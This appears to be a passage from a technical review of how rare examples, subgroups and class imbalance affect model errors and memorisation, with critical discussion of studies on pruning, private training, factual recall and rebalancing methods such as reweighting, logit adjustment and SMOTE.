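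These findings are consistent with those on classifiers because label memorisation and copying differ. Label memorisation is low for a typical example because the model can predict its label from the rest of the data. Copying only requires the model's output to match a training example, which is easier when the example consists of common parts. A typical portrait can therefore be among the first that a generator copies, even though including it in a classifier's training data has little effect on whether the classifier labels it correctly.

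The distinction applies to language models too. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends label memorisation to text by comparing how many of a document's tokens a model predicts correctly with and without that document in its training data. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with 400 models that found high counterfactual memorisation mainly for unconventional text, such as tables, passages in capitals and multilingual pages. Exact copying, by contrast, often results from repetition in the training data, according to another survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). If a sentence occurs in 1,000 documents, a model may reproduce it perfectly, but removing one of those documents would change almost nothing. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*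 (2025) points out that a measure based on reproduction can even count "Good morning" as memorised.

This explains why classifiers and diffusion models seem to disagree, but it does not show that every generator copies common examples first. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which rare or atypical text was overrepresented among the passages language models copied. They leave open whether models that predict one token at a time behave like diffusion models.

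### From planted rarity to natural rarity

In natural data, a rare subgroup may also have less reliable labels or lack an informative feature. We can't use an experiment with an inserted task to determine how much of such a subgroup's error comes from its rarity.

Inserted tasks also have little connection with the rest of the data. Huang and colleagues chose tokens at random and gave them arbitrary values so that ordinary text would not teach the task. A natural rare subgroup usually shares features with common ones. These shared features can help the model, as they did for the missing combinations in Weiss's voting task, or mislead it, as in the parity task. The frequency at which a model learned the inserted task therefore can't be used as a threshold for natural subgroups.

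The frequency of a natural task is hard to measure because the same task can appear in many forms. Huang and colleagues estimated it for two tasks that already occurred in their training text. One was to complete "it has increased from X to" with a number larger than X, and the other was to add two numbers below 100. They searched for fixed phrases, which gave only a lower bound on each task's frequency. The models learned the inserted comparison task and the two natural tasks roughly in order of estimated frequency, but two natural tasks are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

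Removing examples from natural data avoids the artificial tasks, but researchers no longer control which subgroup becomes rarer. A high memorisation value can indicate a rare subgroup, an ambiguous image or a wrong label. The pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are better evidence of a shared subgroup, but a rare image can be paired only if the test set happens to contain a similar one.

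## Where errors fall in trained models

Ordinary models usually make a disproportionate share of their errors on rare examples. The earliest evidence comes from decision trees and rule lists, where researchers can count the training examples behind each prediction.

### Small disjuncts

Each path through a decision tree ends in a rule, such as "if a member of Congress voted for this bill and against that one, predict Republican". Researchers call these rules disjuncts, because the tree predicts a class when any rule for that class applies. A disjunct's size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. In 1989, Holte, Acker and Porter described "the problem of small disjuncts", which is that rules based on few training examples make errors far more often than other rules. They had only two datasets, and the next few studies had one or two each. In 2000, Weiss and Hirsh's *A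 Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* introduced a measure of the problem and applied it to 30 datasets.

Error concentration compares where a classifier's errors fall with where its correct answers fall. Suppose a classifier has three rules and gets 100 test examples right and 10 wrong. The table lists the rules from smallest to largest and adds up their shares of the correct answers and errors.

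| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Running share of correct answers | Running share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 6 | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 30 | 3 | 40% | 90% |
| Large | 60 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives a curve from 0% to 100%. If every rule had the same error rate, the curve would be a diagonal line. Here it rises above the diagonal, and the area between them is 0.325. The largest possible area is 0.5, so the error concentration is 0.325/0.5 = 0.65. A value of 1 means that all the errors come from the smallest rules, and a negative value means that they come mostly from the large rules.

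On a dataset of 435 congressional voting records, the tree-building program C4.5 produced about 50 rules, 45 of which had fewer than ten training examples each. Rules with at most four examples accounted for 5% of the correct answers and 73% of the errors, and the error concentration was 0.848. Across the 30 datasets, C4.5's error concentration averaged 0.471 and ranged from 0.040 to 0.874. Ripper, which learns lists of rules, had a similar average of 0.445.

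An accurate classifier can have a high error concentration. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, found a value above 0.5 on every dataset where the error rate was below 12%. Classifiers trained on these datasets tend to have large, highly accurate rules, so the few remaining errors fall in the smaller rules. For the same reason, increasing the training data ninefold lowered C4.5's average error from 23.4% to 18.4% but raised its error concentration from 0.347 to 0.471.

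### Pruning a decision tree

Pruning simplifies a tree by removing branches that the data support only weakly. Larger rules then take over the examples that the removed rules used to classify. On the voting records, pruning left only 7 of the 45 small rules. The error rate fell from 6.9% to 5.3% and the error concentration from 0.848 to 0.712. Over all 30 datasets, pruning lowered C4.5's average error concentration from 0.471 to 0.335. (Weiss's article gives the second figure as 0.375 in its text, but the values in its table average 0.335.)

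This drop does not mean that pruning solved the problem. Weiss tested classifiers that answer only when one of their largest rules applies. When those rules covered half of the training examples, the average error was 11.4% without pruning and 12.9% with it. Pruning reduced the error only when the rules in use covered more than 80% of the examples. The examples from the deleted rules had a lower error rate than before, but they made the large rules less reliable.

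Pruning also achieved only part of the theoretically possible reduction in error. It lowered C4.5's average error from 18.4% to 17.5%, but the error would have been 15.2% if the smallest rules, which together cover a tenth of the training examples, had been as accurate as the rest.

### Pruned neural networks

Pruning a neural network means setting many of its weights to zero, usually those already small. The pruned network takes less storage and can run faster. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the change differed between groups. The table shows each group's error rate after pruning, calculated from the original rate and the relative increase they report.

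| Type of error | Before pruning | After pruning | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without blond hair, labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Women without blond hair, labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6% |
| Blond men, labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond women, labelled not blond | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows and link them to the scarcity of blond men, the rarest group, who make up 0.85% of the training set, compared with 14% for blond women. But the first row covers men who are not blond, a large group. The errors on blond men are in the third row. Pruning raised their error rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 8 for blond women, and most of the error on blond men was there before pruning.

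The results do support a weaker claim, that pruning raises error more on the minority class than on the majority. Blond people of both sexes make up about 15% of the training set, and pruning raised the error on them from 22.0% to 29.6%. The error on everyone else rose only from 2.7% to 3.1%.

Later results on image models have been mixed. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased if developers prune them carefully and train them further afterwards, but that bias emerges at higher levels of pruning. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on two types of network and two medical datasets. One dataset had chest X-rays in 20 classes, with 88 to 44,625 training images per class, and the other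 had eight kinds of skin lesion. With all four methods, rarer classes generally lost performance earlier and lost more of it, though there were exceptions.

The way they measured performance probably exaggerates this trend. They used average precision, which rewards a model for ranking images with a disease above images without it, and reported the loss as a percentage of the original score. A random ranking scores roughly the class's share of the images, which in the test set is 38% for X-rays with no finding and 0.3% for the rarest disease. If the common class started at 60%, it could lose at most about 37% of its score before reaching chance, while a rare disease that started at 20% could lose almost 99%. Some of the trend would therefore appear even if pruning reduced every class to random guessing.

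Compressed language models can show the opposite pattern. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Some methods removed weights or layers, while others stored the weights less precisely. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the original models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on popular subjects than on obscure ones. The compressed models were usually still more accurate on popular subjects, but they kept a larger fraction of their original accuracy on obscure ones. After the mildest layer removal, one model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about more popular subjects.

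This result doesn't show that compression protects rare knowledge, because a model can sometimes guess an obscure athlete's sport without knowing anything about the athlete, and correct guesses count as knowledge in the score. Many of the obscure questions that a model originally got right may have been guesses of this kind, which compression might not affect. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the effect of compression on bias is still an open question, and results depend on the method, the task and the groups compared.

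### Private training

Differentially private training constrains a model differently, by limiting how much it can learn from any one example. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each other digit. They compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s.

| Training method | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
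|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private (ε = 6.2) | 77% | 98% |

DP-SGD clips the gradients and adds noise. Either step alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the damage came from the combination. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of each other common digit. In ordinary training, the network initially makes large errors on the 8s, and their larger gradients partly compensate for their small number. Clipping removes this advantage, and the added noise then drowns out what remains of their gradients. Training for longer did not close the gap.

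Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarer groups of animals and plants. Reptiles were one exception. Both the ordinary and the private model classified them well, although they were relatively scarce in the wildlife photographs.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports further exceptions. Although private training lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on a scarce class and by only 7 on the well-represented classes, the minority group in two census datasets did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. A group's size is therefore not enough to predict how much accuracy it loses. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives separate contributions from the group's share of the data, the strength of its features and the effect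 of clipping.

Part of the gap may also come from poorly chosen training settings. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 argument that private training does more harm to some groups mainly when developers reuse settings tuned for ordinary training, such as the learning rate. The 2025 paper questions whether this holds for every measure of performance, since the gaps in accuracy and AUC need not change together. Zhang and colleagues found that private networks did worse on atypical images, which supports the original finding for unusual examples but does not settle how far better tuning would narrow the gap.

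### Hidden subgroups in medical imaging

In the pruning study, each disease had its own label, so the researchers could measure the loss for each one. A subgroup within a single diagnosis is easier to miss. For example, the collapsed-lung model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined did much worse on patients without a chest drain than on patients with one.

A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so doctors have usually already diagnosed the patients who have one. Finding the untreated patients matters more clinically, but they made up only a fifth of the cases. The overall score therefore mostly reflected how well the model recognised patients who were already being treated.

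The enlarged-heart model tested by Bissoto and colleagues failed differently. It was 89% accurate on one subgroup but missed about nine in ten of the enlarged hearts in it. At most about one in eight patients in that subgroup can have had an enlarged heart, because otherwise the missed cases alone would have pushed accuracy below 89%. The subgroup didn't look like a problem because the failures were confined to its few sick patients.

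### Factual recall in language models

For language models, a rare example might be a fact that few documents mention. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) showed that models answer questions more accurately when more of their training documents mention the relevant people or things, and that larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines the two effects in one formula.

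They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Each model received a quality score between 0 and 1 on each topic. The main analysis covered 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex index, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. S stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers could not inspect. The table shows what the formula predicts.

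| Model size | Topic with 1 million works | Topic with 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 |

A topic that is a tenth as common requires a model about twice as large for the same quality, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2. For very rare topics, the required size soon becomes impractical. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The published coefficients give about 33 trillion.)

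Their explanation is that a model stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts interfere with each other. Facts that appear often in training leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. This resembles the competition for capacity that Huang and colleagues studied by inserting a task into the training text at different frequencies. The formula is consistent with interference, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

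Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and model size and topic frequency together explain 60%. Models of the same size but with different training differed in quality by as much as 0.23, a difference the formula cannot capture.

Topics with few works are also harder for a reason other than low frequency, even for a model that has learned every work equally well. A model listing ten references on climate change can choose from more than a million works, including many famous ones, whereas for school dropout it has to know almost a third of the indexed works on the topic. Comparing the works that models recalled correctly partly avoids this problem. The median work recalled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model reached further into the tail.

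Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used accuracy on obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. A model can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened the way it can work out an arithmetic problem, so it needs to store that fact in its parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size explained 91% of the variation.

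The gain from larger models depended on how obscure the facts were. A tenfold increase in model size added 7 points on the easiest questions, 30 on those at the fourth level and 2 on the most obscure. Small models already answered most of the easiest questions correctly, while even the largest answered few of the most obscure ones.

The resulting size estimates are rough. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

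The close fit also results partly from how Li chose the questions. Li used six models of increasing capability to set each question's level, and discarded questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. This removes ambiguous questions, but also questions that a small model can genuinely answer and a large one can't. The remaining questions therefore favour larger models to some extent.

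### Separating rarity from difficulty and bad labels

The main weakness of all this evidence is that rare examples in natural data may also be noisier, closer to another class or more likely to be mislabeled. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) regard rarity as necessary but not sufficient for what they call long-tail knowledge. For instance, words from less common languages are rare in the training text, and language models also split them into more fragments than English words, which makes them harder to learn.

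Small disjuncts have the same problem. If one training example has the wrong label, an unpruned tree may create a separate rule for it, and that rule will misclassify similar examples. The rule looks like a rare case because it covers so few examples, but it comes from a mislabeled common case. When Weiss gave 10% of the voting records random labels, the tree formed more small rules and its error rate rose from 6.9% to 9.0%. With pruning, the error rate was 5.3% both with and without the noise, which suggests that pruning removed most of the false rules.

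Class imbalance explains another part of the pattern. Small rules are more likely to predict the minority class, and minority-class predictions are more likely to be wrong because fewer test examples belong to that class. Weiss compared natural and balanced versions of 26 datasets, with the same number of training examples in each version. Balancing the classes lowered the average error concentration from 0.496 to 0.396. Class imbalance therefore accounted for about a fifth of the concentration.

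The MNIST experiment on private training controls for difficulty, but not in its main comparison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose 8 as the scarce digit because ordinary networks misclassified it most often, and they compared it with 2, which networks seldom confuse with 8. The gap between 77% and 98% accuracy therefore reflects both scarcity and difficulty. But they also varied the number of 8s, and accuracy on 8s depended on that number, which difficulty alone can't explain.

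Comparing a group with itself before and after pruning, as Hooker and colleagues did, removes the errors that the group had from the start. It doesn't rule out that pruning does more damage to difficult examples, whether or not they are rare. Rare attributes were overrepresented among the portraits whose most common predicted label changed after pruning, but the original networks had classified only about half of these portraits correctly, so many were difficult to begin with. Khalid and colleagues likewise compared each disease with its own original score, but did not test whether the rarer diseases were also harder to see.

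Li used an automated search to look for bad questions and found 89 with a known error or an ambiguous name, such as one shared by two researchers. Most of them were among the more obscure questions. Removing them raised the share of variation explained by model size only from 90.0% to 91.0%, so bad questions were not the reason larger models did better. Smith and colleagues found that their automatic check of whether a reference was real agreed with human judgements 94% of the time. But they could not change how often a topic appeared in training, and they conclude that only a controlled training experiment could show that frequency causes the difference in recall.

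## Reweighting, resampling and moving the threshold

When every training example has a class or group label, a developer can make the rare group count for more. The simplest way is to train as usual and move the decision threshold afterwards.

### Moving the threshold

In the two-Gaussian example, where the majority is nine times as large as the minority, moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the means lowers the minority's error rate from 54% to 15.9% but raises the average error rate from 7.0% to 15.9%. At the midpoint, an example's probability of belonging to the minority is 10%, the same as the minority's share of the data. The new rule therefore predicts "minority" whenever this probability exceeds 10%, rather than 50%.

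If missing a minority example is c times as bad as a false alarm, the rule that minimizes expected harm predicts "minority" when the probability of that class exceeds 1/(1 + c). A developer who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm, but less than nine times as bad, would therefore set the threshold between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Cost of a miss | Probability threshold | Minority error | Majority error | Average error | "Minority" predictions that are correct |
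|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 74% |
| 3 | 25% | 32.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 55% |
| 9 | 10% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 37% |

Xia and Klusowski argue that developers who complain that a classifier nearly always predicts the majority want a classifier for a population in which the classes are equally common. The midpoint is the best cut-off for that population. Moving the threshold there changes the objective without making the classifier any better at telling the classes apart, so whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each type of error is.

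### The same correction for many classes

A neural network with many classes gives each class a score, or logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. Logit adjustment corrects each logit for the class's frequency. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues revived the method for long-tailed data in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020). *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the correction from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the class's share of the training data times the probability of such an image within the class. Subtracting the logarithm of the class's share from its logit removes the share from this product.

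Suppose three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the training data, and a network's predicted probabilities for an image are 70%, 24% and 6%. Dividing each probability by the class's share and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives 8%, 28% and 64%, so the prediction changes from the most common class to the rarest. With two classes, the adjustment puts the threshold at the midpoint, as before.

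Developers can also build the adjustment into training by adding the logarithm of each class's share to its logit in the loss, then predicting with the unadjusted logits. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both versions minimise the balanced error.

The derivation assumes that a class looks the same in the training and test data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this is doubtful for rare classes, because a few training images don't show how varied the class is. A network that has memorised those images gives them higher scores than it gives new images from the same class, and we can't calculate the size of that difference from the class's share of the data.

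Combining corrections can also overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports results on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest. With logit adjustment, accuracy was 62.4% on the common classes and 26.1% on the rarest. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4% but cut it to 48.7% on the common ones, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. Balanced sampling already removes the effect of the class shares, so using both methods corrected for it twice. In the two-Gaussian example, a double correction would swap the errors, giving 1.8% for the minority and 54% for the majority.

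### What weights do with unlimited data

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each minority example by a constant. If the weights are inversely proportional to the class sizes, the weighted average loss equals the average loss in a population with equally sized classes. A flexible model with unlimited data then learns the best rule for that population. In the two-Gaussian example, logistic regression with a weight of 9 on the minority would put its cut-off at the midpoint.

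In this limit, weights do the same job as a threshold. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, build on a formula that relates the two. If the minority's share is p and weighting raises it to p*, the weighted model's odds for any example are the true odds multiplied by

p*(1 − p) / (p(1 − p*)).

Raising a class's share of the data from 10% to 50% multiplies its odds by 9, so a predicted probability of 10% becomes 50% and one of 50% becomes 90%. The examples keep the same ranking, so in this limit moving the unweighted model's threshold can achieve any result that weighting can.

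The equivalence can fail when the model's capacity is limited. Sakho and colleagues studied decision trees with unlimited data but a fixed depth. In one case, the minority's probability rises steadily from 5% to 25% along a single feature that runs from 0 to 1. An unweighted tree first splits the data at 0.50, while a tree with equally weighted classes splits at 0.43, closer to the end where the minority is scarcer. Both trees still offer the same trade-off between finding the minority and avoiding false alarms. But in simulations where the minority's probability had an isolated peak, which resembles a rare subgroup, weighting gave better results at the same depth. A tree with few splits can separate only some regions, and weights can change which ones.

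### Why the weights stop mattering

A model that can fit every training label doesn't have to trade one group's training errors against another's. As a result, reweighting the examples doesn't change the max-margin boundary that a linear classifier eventually approaches on separable data.

A small example shows how their effect fades. Suppose the majority example nearest to the boundary is at −1 on a line and the nearest minority example is at +1. The classifier's score is wx + b, and a positive score means "minority". Once both examples have large scores on the correct side, the logistic loss on each is close to e^(−m), where m is the size of its score. With a weight of ω on the minority, the total loss is

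ωe^(−(w + b)) + e^(−(w − b)).

For a given w, the loss is smallest when b = (ln ω)/2, which puts the boundary at −(ln ω)/(2w). But training can always reduce the loss by increasing w, and as w grows, the boundary moves back toward the midpoint. With a weight of 9, the boundary is 0.22 from the midpoint when w is 5 and 0.02 when w is 50. It moves slowly because w grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps.

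*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) first demonstrated this fading in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. Changing the weights therefore altered the predictions no more than changing the random start did. Byrd and Lipton found the same fading when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

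The classes were the same size in the main experiment, so the weights created an imbalance instead of correcting one. But Byrd and Lipton also removed some of the cat or dog images and gave the other class a lower weight to match. In another test, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting improved the weighted test accuracy early in training, but the benefit later faded.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored part of the class weights' effect. In the example on the line, the penalty stops w from growing, so the boundary stays off-centre. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit w and did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton consider the penalty an awkward solution because the influence of the class weights then depends on a setting unrelated to the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu,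 Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of the fading.

### Why reweighting works if training stops early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the period before the effect of the weights fades. They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

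Their explanation uses a simplified network that can place each training example anywhere in its feature space and minimises squared error. Each distinction the network has to learn corresponds to a singular value of the matrix of training labels, which measures how strongly that distinction shows up in the data. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its singular value. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the singular value for telling two common classes apart is √R times as large as the one for telling two rare classes apart. The network therefore takes √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart, which is 3.2 times as long for R = 10 and 10 times as long for R = 100.

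Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove most of the delay. The slowest distinction then takes 13% longer than the fastest for R = 10, 29% longer for R = 100, and never more than 41% longer. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so weighting helps only if training stops before the unweighted network catches up.

The theory agrees with the digit experiment only qualitatively. The experiment used weights inversely proportional to class size itself, which would overcorrect in the simplified network and make it learn the rare classes first. The theory also describes accuracy on the training examples, so it doesn't show how well an early-stopped network classifies new examples of the rare classes. In the experiment, though, test accuracy on the rare digits did improve much earlier with weights.

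### Losses that change the margins

Instead of weighting the loss, a developer can require the network to classify rare classes by a wider margin. The label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) sets each class's margin in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the class's size, so a class with 50 images needs a margin 3.2 times as wide as a class with 5,000. Its inventors derived this rule from a bound on test error, according to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023).

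LDAM subtracts this margin from the correct class's logit inside the loss. In the example on the line, subtracting ln ω from the score has the same effect as a weight of ω, because ωe^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln ω)). The effect of subtracting a constant therefore fades as the effect of a weight does, once the scores are much larger than the constant. The same is true of logit adjustment in the loss, but not of logit adjustment applied after training.

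Kini and colleagues proposed the vector-scaling loss, which can also multiply the scores. For two classes, with y = +1 for the minority and −1 for the majority, and a score f(x), it is

ω_y log(1 + e^(ι_y) e^(−Δ_y y f(x))).

Here ω_y is an ordinary weight, ι_y is an additive constant and Δ_y is a multiplicative factor. When Δ_y = 1, setting ι_y = 0 gives the usual weighted loss, and other values of ι_y give logit adjustment and LDAM.

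Only the multiplicative factors still affect the boundary after long training. If Δ is 1/3 for the minority and 1 for the majority, a minority example needs a score three times as large to have the same loss, however large the scores become. On the line, the boundary settles at −0.5, where the minority's margin is 1.5 and the majority's is 0.5. Kini and colleagues proved that for any separable dataset, a linear classifier trained this way approaches the widest-margin boundary whose minority and majority margins have the ratio Δ₋/Δ₊.

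The same factors harm minority learning at the start of training. When all scores are zero, Δ acts as an ordinary weight, so a factor of 1/3 makes the minority count for a third as much. A larger ι for the minority offsets this until the scores grow, which is why the loss includes both Δ and ι.

Kini and colleagues also applied their Gaussian theory to two groups that share the same labels but have different means. When one group made up 5% of the data, the ordinary max-margin classifier had the lowest average error but the largest gap between the groups' error rates. Widening the small group's margin narrowed the gap but raised average error, and the gap disappeared at a certain ratio of the small group's margin to the large group's. That ratio was higher when there were more features per example.

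Kini and colleagues then tested the losses on image collections in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. The table shows accuracy on test sets with classes of equal size.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, sizes decline gradually | CIFAR-10, half the classes small | CIFAR-100, sizes decline gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Class weights | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% |
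| LDAM | 73.4% | 66.6% | 39.6% |
| LDAM with class weights late in training | 77.0% | 76.9% | 42.0% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% |
| Multiplicative factors only | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% |
| Vector scaling | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% |

Vector scaling ranked first, but it includes the two methods above it as special cases, and the researchers chose the settings on the same images they used to report accuracy. Logit adjustment did better than the multiplicative factors in every column, although the theory predicts that its effect fades as training continues. Practical training often stops well before the point the theorem describes, and these networks probably did too. In one of the researchers' own runs, a network with multiplicative factors had fitted only about 93% of its training images after 200 passes.

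### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest of the groups' average losses instead of the overall average loss. Training typically gives each group a weight and repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest current loss. In the two-Gaussian example, with the classes as groups, this puts the threshold at the midpoint. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the developer does not have to choose the weights.

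Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights when the network can fit every label. Every group's training loss approaches zero, even if the network has only memorised that group's examples, so the highest training loss no longer identifies the group with the highest test error. Regularisation, such as a strong L2 penalty or early stopping, keeps training losses well above zero. A group that the model handles badly therefore still has a high loss, and group DRO still gives it more weight.

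Kini and colleagues compared group DRO with their own loss, group-specific vector scaling, on the Waterbirds photographs. After 300 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 75.2% with group DRO, 76.7% with vector scaling and 79.9% with group DRO and multiplicative factors together. The difference between group DRO and vector scaling is smaller than the variation between runs. The effect of group DRO had again not faded completely after 300 passes. The network also used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals and which preserved some of the effect of weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

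### Creating synthetic minority examples

Copying minority examples is equivalent to weighting them. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE), introduced in 2002, creates new ones instead. It picks a minority example at random, picks one of that example's five nearest neighbours within the minority class, and places a new example at a random point on the line segment between them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works cite the method.

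The new points help only if they resemble real minority examples. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, proved that a classifier trained with SMOTE has an excess balanced loss of at most the order of

1/√n₁ + (k/n₁)^(1/d),

where n₁ is the number of minority examples, k the number of neighbours and d the number of features. The first term is the usual cost of a small sample, and the second comes from the distance between neighbours. With 1,000 minority examples and five neighbours, the first term is 0.03. The second is 0.07 with two features and 0.59 with ten. Halving it with ten features would take 1,024 times as many minority examples.

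Xia and Klusowski derived an upper bound for SMOTE with a similar extra term, which is absent from their bound for plain copying. They therefore expect copying to work better unless there are few features. Comparing upper bounds cannot prove this, but their experiments were consistent with it.

The bound of Ahmad and colleagues favours a small k, but a small k was not always best in their simulations. In one case with four features and a minority share of 10%, a nearest-neighbour classifier did best when SMOTE used 45 to 60 neighbours. For logistic regression, the choice of k made almost no difference.

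Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, showed that both small and large k cause problems. The distance between a synthetic point and the example it started from is of order (k/n₁)^(1/d). If k stays at 5 while the minority class grows, this distance shrinks to zero and SMOTE nearly copies its examples. A larger k gives more varied points but worsens SMOTE's shortage of points near the edge of the minority's region. This shortage arises because a new point always lies between two existing ones, so it can never extend the region outwards. For the default k and a large sample, it affects only an extremely thin strip along the edge.

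*Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) proves that SMOTE's synthetic points approach the true minority distribution as the sample grows, and suggests that using a single neighbour gives the fastest convergence. But exact copies of the original minority points would also converge, so this result doesn't show that the synthetic points add anything to the originals.

SMOTE does little for a rare subgroup inside the minority class. It chooses its starting points uniformly, so a subgroup with 10% of the class gets about 10% of the new points. If the subgroup is very small, SMOTE can do harm. Suppose the negatives in the three-cluster mixture were a minority class and the training set contained only one rare negative. Its five nearest neighbours would all be common negatives, on the far side of the positives. About half of the "negative" points that SMOTE made from it would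 land within two standard deviations of the positives' centre.

### What the benchmarks favour

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling across many tabular datasets and types of classifier. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons on G-mean, the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies at a fixed threshold. It scored higher in 49.7% on AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. We would expect this pattern if SMOTE mainly moves the threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, moving the threshold directly gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE.

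Weaker classifiers may gain more from rebalancing. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. Rebalancing may also help more when the imbalance is severe. A study of SMOTE by Sakho and colleagues found that random forests did best without any rebalancing on 11 of 13 datasets. When they cut the minority share of some datasets to as little as 1%, some rebalancing methods did better than none, though SMOTE helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

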